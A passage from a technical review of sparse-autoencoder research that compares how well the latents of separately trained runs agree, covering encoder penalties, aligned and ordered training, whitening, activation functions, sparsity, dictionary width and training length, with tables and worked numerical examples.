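| Tied start, no penalty | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Tied start, L1 | 0.549 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tied start, L2 | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The paper emphasizes the rise in the last column to 22.5% with L2, from a baseline of 1.9% in its text and 1.74% in its table. Over all latents, the strict count rose only to 12.5%, and both looser measures fell. The last two columns imply that at most 56% of the L2 latents were still live, and the dead latents' atoms probably lower the averages. The L1 penalty did better than L2 on every measure over all latents.

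The second row helps explain why a penalty on the encoder made such a difference. The tied start and fixed atom length had already raised the share of atoms with a close neighbour in the other run from 3.6% to 48.3%, with almost no downside. But fewer than 2% of the latents met the strict definition, which also requires the encoder rows to match, so the encoders were the main obstacle.

The language-model experiments used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, again with three seeds. An L2 penalty with $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$ raised the fraction of live latents that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%, and raised the mean nearest-neighbour cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The improvement was similar at all four values of $k$, from 40 to 320.

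But the penalty also removed most of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, all 16,384 latents were live without it and only 1,699 with it. The shared fraction of live latents rose from less than 2% to 35%, while the number of shared latents roughly doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600.

The unpenalized runs were also unusually poor. Fewer than 10% of their atoms had a neighbour with similarity above 0.7, whereas Li's runs on the same model, with dictionaries of the same size, overlapped by about 20% at the stricter threshold of 0.9. The penalty's benefit might be smaller with a stronger baseline.

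The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from the penalty choosing a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn largely similar features. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries agree more closely across runs supports this explanation. Nobody has yet compared a penalized SAE with an ordinary one that has as many latents as survive the penalty. Even if the two are equivalent, the penalty would save a search over dictionary sizes. However, it would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to cover as many features as possible.

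On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, penalized SAEs often achieved some of the best trade-offs between four scores. One score measures how well the language model predicts text using the SAE's reconstructions. None of the four is explained variance, so it is hard to compare how much the penalty worsens reconstruction with the effect of other methods.

The paper also tested steering, which means adding an atom to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the text had moved toward the concept in the latent's explanation. Among latents with a valid explanation, the success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalized SAE. All 300 sampled latents of the ordinary SAE had a valid explanation, but only 185 of 300 did for the penalized SAE. If the other 115 were counted as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate would be 8.0%,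 and the difference could easily be chance. Among latents with valid explanations, the explanation was a better guide to steering in the penalized SAE, although the correlation between the two was still only 0.144.

### Fixing the inner product of each encoder row and its atom

The L2 penalty only encourages encoder rows to agree with their atoms, whereas *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes one part of that agreement exact. The paper defines a latent's alignment score as the inner product $w_i \cdot a_i$ of its encoder row and its atom. In public SAEs for three language models, the scores form two groups, one near zero. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a counterpart in a larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and had somewhat better automatic explanations (correlation 0.32).

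Aligned training gives every latent a score of 1. The optimizer adjusts a free vector $v_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i\cdot a_i}{\|a_i\|^2}\,a_i.$$

This adds just enough of the atom to $v_i$ to bring their inner product to 1. It projects $v_i$ onto the plane of vectors that have inner product 1 with the atom.

Take the atom $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, and the free vector $v = (-0.3, 0.85)$. Their inner product is 0.5, so the formula adds half of the atom:

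$$w = (-0.3,\ 0.85) + 0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0,\ 1.25).$$

For the input $2a = (1.2, 1.6)$, this row gives an activation of 2, and the latent reconstructs the input exactly. Using $v$ itself as the encoder row would give an activation of 1, and the latent would reconstruct only half of the input.

The part of $w$ perpendicular to the atom is still free, and it can keep the latent inactive when other atoms are present. If the dictionary also contains $b = (1, 0)$, an input equal to $b$ gives this latent an activation of 0, whereas an encoder row equal to the atom would give a false activation of 0.6. This probably explains why weight tying, which forces every encoder row to equal its atom throughout training, reduced dead latents in Brzozowski and Chung's experiments but made reconstruction worse.

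Aligned training sets the diagonal of $W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ to 1 and leaves the other entries free. Perfect recovery of the codes would require the whole product to be the identity matrix.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this constraint makes runs agree by removing a rotational freedom that lets them reach different, equally valid dictionaries. But it removes only one of the 768 dimensions in which each encoder row can vary in Pythia-160M, and it doesn't restrict the atoms. Rotating the encoder and decoder together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the constraint still holds. In the earlier example of two perpendicular pairs of atoms in one plane, both pairs satisfy the constraint if the encoder rows equal the atoms. If aligned runs agree more, a likelier reason is that the constraint rules out latents that barely respond to their own atoms.

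The main experiments used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 50 million training tokens and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| | Pythia-160M, 50M tokens | Gemma 2 2B, 50M tokens | Gemma 2 2B, 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at equal L0 | better | better | better |
| Dead latents | near zero | near zero | fewer |
| Agreement between seeds | – | better | – |

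Aligned training improved the reconstruction of ReLU SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity penalty tested. About 20% of the latents in the smallest ordinary ReLU dictionaries were dead, and aligned training brought this close to zero without an auxiliary loss. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also had fewer dead latents, but on Gemma their reconstruction improved only in what the paper calls the low-sparsity regime. With 500 million tokens, the aligned SAE reconstructed better than both an ordinary SAE and SAEBench's public ones.

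The projection adds very little computation. It takes about three multiplications per encoder weight at each step, compared with 2,048 for encoding a batch of 2,048 activations. On the test of removing a spurious correlation, aligned SAEs did better than ordinary ones on Pythia at every sparsity level, but on Gemma ordinary SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110.

There is much less evidence on agreement than on reconstruction, and it comes from the 65,000-latent Gemma dictionaries after 50 million tokens. Brzozowski and Chung plotted the nearest-neighbour distance between runs during training, and the aligned runs became closer together early and stayed closer. In their paper on archetypal SAEs, they cite this as a viable route to stabilization.

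The score covers all latents, so part of the gap may come from dead ones. Suppose live latents match at 0.70 with either method, and a fifth of the ordinary SAE's latents are dead, with atoms still near their random starting directions. Those atoms would match at about 0.09 by chance, which would lower the ordinary SAE's average to 0.58. If aligned training left no dead latents, it would score 0.12 higher without improving agreement among live latents. Comparing only live latents would settle this without new training.

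### Ranking the latents

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE already put its latents in a coarse order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every latent. Their ordered SAE minimizes

$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p(\ell)\,\bigl\|x - W_{\text{dec}}\Lambda_\ell\,z\bigr\|_2^2,$$

where $\Lambda_\ell$ keeps the first $\ell$ latents and sets the rest to zero, and the positive weights $p(\ell)$ add up to one. The first latent contributes to every term and the last to only one, so training has a reason to put the most useful latents first.

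Wang and colleagues state a theorem that assumes the data are sparse sums of atoms from a dictionary that meets the spark condition. They claim that if the activations are non-negative, the best ordered SAE recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. These assumptions already make the dictionary unique apart from the order of its atoms, so the theorem could determine only that order, which doesn't affect the matched cosine similarity.

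The theorem also fails in some simple cases. Suppose that half of the inputs are $(1, 0)$, the other half are $(0.6, 0.8)$, and each code may use one latent. The true dictionary consists of those two atoms. It makes no error with both latents, but the first latent alone misses half of the inputs completely, for an average error of 0.5. If the two terms have equal weight, the loss is 0.25. If the first atom instead points halfway between the two inputs and is used for all of them, the error is 0.2 with one latent or with two, so the loss is 0.2, lower than the true dictionary's. The proof misses such cases because it assumes that adjusting the last atom can always reduce any remaining error.

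Agreement could still improve, because two runs could both learn the same blended atom. Ordering can also distinguish between rotated dictionaries, which the L2 penalty and aligned training can't do. In the earlier plane example, one latent of run B reconstructs the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ exactly, while the best single latent of run A leaves an error of 0.36. A loss that includes the reconstruction from the first latent alone would favour run B on that input. In linear autoencoders with perpendicular atoms, the same kind of loss singles out the principal components instead of just the subspace they span.

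Wang and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions and five active atoms per input. Some atoms were much more common than others. They trained each type of autoencoder with ten different seeds.

| | Matched cosine between runs | Matched cosine with true atoms | Correlation with true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
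| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE did best on all four measures, but agreement between runs improved much less than recovery of the true atoms. Its agreement of 0.664 is about what we would expect if two runs each had a cosine of 0.814 with the true atoms and made unrelated errors, since $0.814^2 = 0.66$. The TopK runs resembled each other more than they resembled the true atoms, so they must have shared some errors.

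The low reconstruction error surprised Wang and colleagues, because a more restricted SAE shouldn't fit better. They ran a second test modelled on Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. When all atoms were about equally common, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all matched the true atoms with a score of about 0.9. The ordered SAE still recovered the order better, with a correlation of about 0.5, but its reconstruction error was now higher than TopK's. The large advantage in the first test may therefore be partly due to poorly trained baselines.

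On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, $k = 80$ and nine seeds, the ordering again worked better than the matching. Wang and colleagues paired the atoms of two runs and computed the rank correlation between their positions, which was close to 0.8 for ordered SAEs and around 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups. Even with a correlation of 0.8 across the whole dictionary, matched latents would typically be about 750 places apart, so a latent's label could not be reused for the latent with the same number in another run.

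Over the whole dictionary, the ordered runs had a lower matched cosine similarity than either kind of Matryoshka SAE. Their early latents agreed better, but this advantage over random groups disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M, it disappeared after about 128 latents, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups agreed better than ordered SAEs. These scores do not separate live latents from dead ones.

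Later latents probably agree less across runs because they hardly train, since only a few terms of the loss include them. In one comparison, two ordered SAEs started from the same weights, but one trained on the Pile and the other on Dolma, another large text collection. They finished with nearly the same order and a matched cosine similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the later latents had moved little from their shared starting weights. If the starting weights differed, these latents would keep different random atoms.

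In the first synthetic test, Wang and colleagues dealt with this problem by freezing the early latents one at a time as they converged, so that further training updated only the rest. They did not do this on Gemma, though it might have helped. The ordered loss also takes more compute because it covers many partial reconstructions. Reconstruction on Gemma was slightly worse, so they compared checkpoints with similar losses rather than SAEs trained for the same length of time.

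### Giving more weight to low-variance directions

Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so the ordinary squared error may give training too little reason to get them right. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with a different measure of error. If $r = \hat{x} - x$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, their loss is

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

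Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by variances near zero. The loss is the ordinary squared error when $\alpha = 0$ and a regularized Mahalanobis loss when $\alpha = 1$, which measures the error in each direction relative to how much the activations vary there.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Under the squared error, an SAE that reconstructed only the first direction would miss about 1% of the total variance. Under the new loss with $\lambda$ near zero, it would miss about 9% of the weighted total at $\alpha = 0.5$ and half at $\alpha = 1$. The new loss doesn't rule out any dictionary, but it puts more weight on errors in low-variance directions.

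On GPT-2, a larger $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable latents, meaning those that recur in at most 5% of other runs. This share is measured over the whole dictionary, so the improvement is not limited to a surviving subset. However, explained variance fell substantially. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because explained variance gives most weight to the directions that the new loss down-weights. Pooling atoms from several runs gave a better trade-off between stability and explained variance.

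Data whitening, a related technique, rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of one. Training an SAE on whitened activations and measuring its error there is equivalent to using the Mahalanobis loss. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) instead trains SAEs to encode whitened activations but converts their reconstructions back to the original scale before computing the error. Whitening then changes the course of training and where the sparsity rule applies, but the error is still the ordinary one.

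| | TopK | TopK, whitened | ReLU | ReLU, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.311 | 0.304 | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.141 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 0.098 |

These are averages over SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening made single latents better at detecting concepts in both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but only the ReLU SAEs improved significantly on the last two tests. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that explained variance fell because whitening treats all directions as equally important, including noisy ones. That would better explain a drop under the Mahalanobis loss. Here the loss still measured error on the original scale, so the whitened TopK SAEs had more of the error they were trained to minimize.

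Sarawatula and Klindt also argue that whitening makes training less sensitive to its starting point. Their evidence is a simulation with two atoms in two dimensions, where the sparsest dictionaries were also the most accurate after whitening but not before. With only two atoms, whitening can make the true directions perpendicular, so training only has to find a rotation. This isn't possible for thousands of atoms in 768 dimensions, because at most 768 directions can all be perpendicular to each other. They did not compare seeds, so the effect of their method on agreement between runs is unknown.

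Such a comparison would also depend on whether one measures the cosines before or after whitening. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ from the centering example have a cosine of 0.98. If they are atoms and the variances are 100 and 1, whitening turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. The same two runs could therefore appear to agree almost perfectly before whitening and not at all after it.

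## How architecture, sparsity, width and training length change agreement

The ordinary choices of activation function, sparsity level, number of latents and amount of training data can change agreement as much as special methods for increasing it. On one layer of GPT-2, replacing TopK with a ReLU and an L1 penalty raised the share of latents that recur in nearly every run from 52% to 81%, though reconstruction got worse.

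### ReLU against TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to switch a latent on and another to set its strength. Earlier studies had reported that ReLU runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, though with smaller dictionaries.

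Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained seven SAE designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. TopK and BatchTopK had the highest agreement between runs, and TopK's matched cosine similarity was about 0.80. Gated SAEs came close, and the standard ReLU SAE did worse.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
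|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Settings compared | similar sparsity | the best for agreement, per design | similar sparsity |
| Score | share of latents with a strict match | mean matched cosine | share recurring in at least 95% of other runs |
| Most consistent | ReLU and Gated | TopK and BatchTopK | ReLU |

The studies disagree more about the ranking than about TopK itself. An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with a much lower share of strict matches, and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported came from a dictionary twice as wide, trained on a different part of Pythia. Song and colleagues also found that matched latents in their TopK runs tended to have similar meanings. They had a language model explain both latents in a sample of matched pairs and rate the similarity of the explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of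 the total, averaged 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the reversed ranking. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design, ReLU included, its highest agreement. If ReLU is more consistent than TopK at equal sparsity, it should usually still be more consistent after tuning, unless the search missed a good penalty or TopK gained more from a smaller $k$.

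Latents that rarely fire are a more likely explanation for the conflicting rankings. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had more of them than their TopK SAE, and they lowered its average agreement. In the ReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, only 0.3% of latents were unstable (recurring in at most 5% of other runs). Dead latents would normally count as unstable, so these SAEs probably had almost none. ReLU may therefore be the more consistent design when nearly all latents are in use and the less consistent one when many are not. The conflict would then come from differences in training, such as the learning rate or the method for reviving inactive latents.

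Duplicate atoms might also inflate ReLU's agreement scores. Choi and colleagues found that ReLU dictionaries were especially prone to duplicates, while TopK dictionaries had many dead atoms in some settings. Under the nearest-neighbour matching that Gerasimov and colleagues used, ten copies of an atom all count as stable even if the other runs contain it only once. They also checked one-to-one matching, but apparently only for TopK. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one to one, which makes duplicates less of a problem, and still found higher agreement for ReLU.

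Gerasimov and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using layer 7 of GPT-2 and 16,384 latents in every dictionary. The HierarchicalTopK method in this table trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
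| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At about 60 active latents, ReLU explains 6 percentage points less variance than TopK, but worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its higher agreement. When the two explain about the same variance, 76% of ReLU's latents are stable, compared with 62% of TopK's, though ReLU uses 91 active latents and TopK uses 32.

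JumpReLU looks like a better compromise. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. HierarchicalTopK is also more stable than ordinary TopK, but it explains 1.6 points less variance for the same $k$. BatchTopK is no more stable than TopK, so letting the number of active latents vary between inputs doesn't seem to improve stability by itself.

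The L1 penalty may help because it can favour one of several dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well, as in the earlier plane example.

Synthetic data allow another comparison because the true atoms are known. Choi and colleagues generated 768-dimensional inputs, each from about 60 active atoms, and gave every SAE as many latents as there were true atoms. The table shows the average cosine between matched learned and true atoms when all true atoms were equally common.

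| True atoms | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 in the last row, so TopK had learned almost nothing about the true atoms. It still explained 40% of the variance there, more than ReLU's 27%, so reconstruction can be a poor measure of how well an SAE has learned the dictionary.

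Song and colleagues' toy experiment favoured TopK instead, but some of its weights were negative, which ordinary ReLU activations can't represent. Choi and colleagues used only positive weights. They also let the number of active atoms vary between inputs, which may have put their TopK SAE at a slight disadvantage because it always used 60 latents.

On real activations, the ranking of designs also depends on whether one compares atoms or codes. Choi and colleagues compared six existing designs with a method of their own, which fits the code to each input by optimization. They used two vision models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The gains they report for their method imply that the existing designs' agreement averaged about 0.71 for atoms and 0.57 for codes. Among the existing designs, MP-SAE had the highest agreement between atoms but did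 much worse on codes, where ReLU and TopK did better than the rest.

ReLU with an L1 penalty is probably more consistent than TopK at equal sparsity, as long as few latents are dead. To settle this, someone would need to repeat Song and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-160M at matched sparsity, with separate scores for live latents.

### The number of active latents

In the TopK rows of the GPT-2 table, reducing $k$ from 80 to 32 raises the stable share from 50% to 62% and cuts the unstable share by more than half. Explained variance falls by 4 points. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap decreases as $k$ increases. Undertrained latents can't explain the decrease, because a larger $k$ gives each latent more training examples on average.

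Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stronger sparsity constraint leaves less freedom in the choice of dictionary, so the seed matters less. The plane example fits this idea, because its two dictionaries reconstruct equally well with two active latents but usually not with one.

JumpReLU seems much less sensitive to sparsity. Its stable share fell only from 62.4% to 60.2% as the number of active latents rose from 29 to 93, and its unstable share did not rise overall.

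Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a far steeper drop in agreement at large $k$. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each $k$ and the same data order for every run. They called a latent stable if both other runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

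Dead latents account for part of the collapse. At $k = 256$, 69% of the latents were dead, compared with less than 2% at the smaller values, but even among latents that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. Most of the collapse also remained when Lim and colleagues replaced the 0.7 threshold with one based on chance similarity in each dictionary. About 13% to 15% of latents then matched at $k = 256$, compared with 66% to 84% at the smaller values.

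The $k = 256$ runs were an extreme case, however. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest $k$ at which the spark condition can hold. More active latents should also make it easier to keep latents alive, so a dead rate of 69% suggests that training went badly. Lim and colleagues used the same learning rate for every $k$, and a different one might have worked better at 256. The gradual decline from $k = 64$ to $k = 128$ is better evidence of how sparsity affects agreement under normal conditions.

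Song and colleagues argue that agreement also falls when $k$ is too small, because the SAE then can't represent concepts consistently. They recommend choosing $k$ by agreement rather than reconstruction, which keeps improving as $k$ grows and so can't identify a best value. In the GPT-2 sweep, agreement was still rising as $k$ fell to 32, the smallest value tested, so the sweep doesn't show at what point $k$ becomes too small.

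### Dictionary width

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries on Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their latents. Overlap depends on more than expansion factor. When they compared models at the same expansion factor of 36, overlap was much lower for Llama 3 8B, whose dictionary had far more latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the dictionary width on three layers of three models. The smallest dictionary has an expansion factor of about 21 on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and about 7 on Gemma 2 2B, and each step to the right doubles it. The stable share is listed first, with the unstable share in brackets.

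| | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% (22%) | 36% (16%) | 39% (9%) |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% (8%) | 44% (7%) | 43% (5%) |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% (3%) | 47% (4%) | 43% (4%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% (14%) | 56% (11%) | 63% (5%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% (6%) | 57% (10%) | 32% (47%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% (6%) | 53% (8%) | 46% (11%) |
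| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% (4%) | 65% (3%) | 59% (2%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% (1%) | 55% (1%) | 48% (2%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% (1%) | 63% (1%) | 51% (2%) |

On Gemma, the share of stable latents falls with width at every layer, as Paulo and Belrose would predict. On the two smaller models, it rises with width at some layers and falls at others. Layer often matters more than width. In the smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, 22% of latents are unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

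Small differences in the table may not mean much. The GPT-2 dictionary for layer 7 with 16,384 latents has a stable share of 45% in this table and 52% in the comparison of designs, perhaps because the number of runs differed. The jump to 47% unstable latents in the widest Pythia dictionary for layer 7 looks more like a training failure than a normal effect of width.

Widening a dictionary can lower the share of latents that are stable while increasing their number. On layer 18 of Gemma, the stable share falls from 68% to 51%, but the number of stable latents triples from about 11,000 to 33,000. Even the widest Pythia dictionary for layer 7 has more than twice as many stable latents as the narrowest. A wide dictionary may therefore be better for collecting many reproducible latents, though a narrow one may be preferable when someone needs to trust an arbitrary latent.

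Width also affects how much training each latent gets. With 1 billion tokens and $k = 64$, the average latent fires about 3.9 million times in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 1 million times in one of 65,536. These studies kept the number of tokens fixed as the dictionary grew, so some of the disagreement in wide dictionaries may come from undertraining.

### Rare concepts and splitting

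Some concepts are much more common than others, so a dictionary can have too many latents for one group of concepts and too few for another. Song and colleagues studied this with synthetic data. They divided 800 true features into ten groups of 80 and made the $i$-th group appear with probability $p_i$ proportional to $1/i$. The SAE had only 80 latents. They found that the number of latents $D_i$ that matched features in group $i$ roughly followed

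$$D_i = m\,\frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4.$$

An exponent above 1 means common groups get more than their proportional share of latents. The most common group supplies 34% of the inputs and gets about 38 latents, or 47% of the dictionary. The rarest group supplies 3.4% of the inputs and gets one or two latents for its 80 features.

If the same formula held for a dictionary of 800 latents, equal to the number of true features, the most common group would get about 376 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest would get about 15. Three groups would have at least as many latents as features, and the other seven would have too few. Song and colleagues' earlier tests showed that both a surplus and a shortage of latents lower agreement. Adding latents moves some groups from shortage to surplus, which may be why width has no consistent effect.

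How often a latent fires does affect agreement between runs on real activations, but mainly at the extremes. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the average matched cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times per million. More than 80% of the latents fell in two ranges that together covered 54 to 26,700 firings per million tokens, with averages of 0.84 and 0.89.

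Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency only weakly predicted whether a latent was stable once they excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. On Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent fired more often than a randomly chosen unstable one about 61% of the time. On GPT-2, frequency predicted stability no better than chance.

Neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor of stability. On Pythia-70M, the stable latent in such a pair had the more crowded atom 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should offer more ways to place the atoms. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent.

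Stable latents and their best matches in other runs mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. This makes it less likely that latents in crowded regions passed the threshold by matching the wrong neighbour. It also means the extra latents in those regions aren't necessarily interchangeable copies. But with only 8,192 latents, these dictionaries may not have been wide enough to have the surplus that Song and colleagues describe.

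A wider dictionary doesn't always split a broad concept. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the atom for golden retrievers in a ReLU dictionary for CLIP had a nearly identical counterpart in a dictionary four times as wide, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. For TopK, the cosine similarity was 0.98.

### Training length

Longer training made runs agree more in every study that measured its effect. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training time on Pythia-160M. In Song and colleagues' runs, agreement rose steadily, and for BatchTopK it was still rising when training ended after about 250,000 steps. BatchTopK started below the Gated SAE but overtook it, so the ranking of the two designs depended on how long they were trained.

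Lim and colleagues measured stability at six points between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share of latents followed an S-shaped curve. It rose from 15% to 76% among the latents used to fit their predictor, a set that excludes latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs. At $k = 256$, the stable share stayed near zero.

The threshold probably contributes to the S shape. If two atoms each have a cosine of 0.80 with the same target direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.64, which doesn't count as a match. If each has a cosine of 0.85 with the target, their cosine with each other is 0.72, which counts. If many atoms reach this range at about the same time, a small improvement in each would produce a large jump in the stable share, while the average cosine would rise more smoothly.

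Training on more data doesn't make all the latents agree across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained separate sets of GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, or roughly 1,300 of the 16,384 latents. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Using ten times as much data as in their main experiment therefore made some latents that had appeared in only some of the runs recur more often, but removed few of those that almost never recurred. This could be because several dictionaries fit the data about equally well, or because runs get stuck in different local minima.

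Reconstruction levels off much earlier. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The table shows the percentage of latents that each smaller run shared with the 500-million-token run, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition.

| | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
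|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The reconstruction score barely changed over the same range. It measures how much of the language model's next-token performance survives when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means all of it survives, and 0 means the SAE does no better than replacing the activations with zeros. For a Qwen BatchTopK SAE with $k = 80$, the score was 0.984 after 5 million tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. But almost any SAE scores close to 1, because replacing activations with zeros harms performance so much. The gap to a perfect score still fell by about a third, from 0.016 to 0.011, so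 reconstruction had not completely levelled off.

Other measures of quality did not change consistently with more training data. In one Qwen SAE, the score for removing a spurious correlation fell from 0.273 after 5 million tokens to −0.012 after 500 million. On Gemma, ReLU SAEs had more feature absorption with more data. Good scores on such tests are therefore not evidence that an SAE has trained long enough for its latents to recur in other runs.

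This study doesn't directly measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. A shared start would also help explain why the ReLU scores are so high after only 5 million tokens, because latents that had barely trained would still match. The ReLU scores are therefore poor evidence for comparing ReLU with TopK. The study also doesn't compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds, which would show how much overlap to expect at best.

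The small runs may also have differed from the large ones in training length, not just in the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and used each activation once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the small runs had fewer steps, the results reflect the length of training as much as the amount of data.

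They also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the best SAEs all have the same dictionary, apart from the order of the latents, and that training finds one of them. Both assumptions are in dispute, so the theorem doesn't show whether more data will make real runs agree.

Feature absorption is unlikely to be the main reason that runs differ. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, while overlap between runs improves in both cases.

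### The choices side by side

Most of these studies varied only the initial weights, so the table says little about differences in data order.

| Choice | Effect on agreement between atoms | Cost | How well the evidence agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 instead of TopK | higher at similar sparsity | about 6 points of explained variance at 60 active latents on GPT-2 | two studies on GPT-2 agree; one on Pythia-160M found the reverse |
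| JumpReLU instead of TopK | higher on GPT-2 | slightly more active latents for the same explained variance | Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher on Pythia-160M |
| Smaller $k$ | higher, at least down to 32 | 4 points of explained variance from $k = 80$ to $k = 32$ | three studies agree; the lower limit is unknown |
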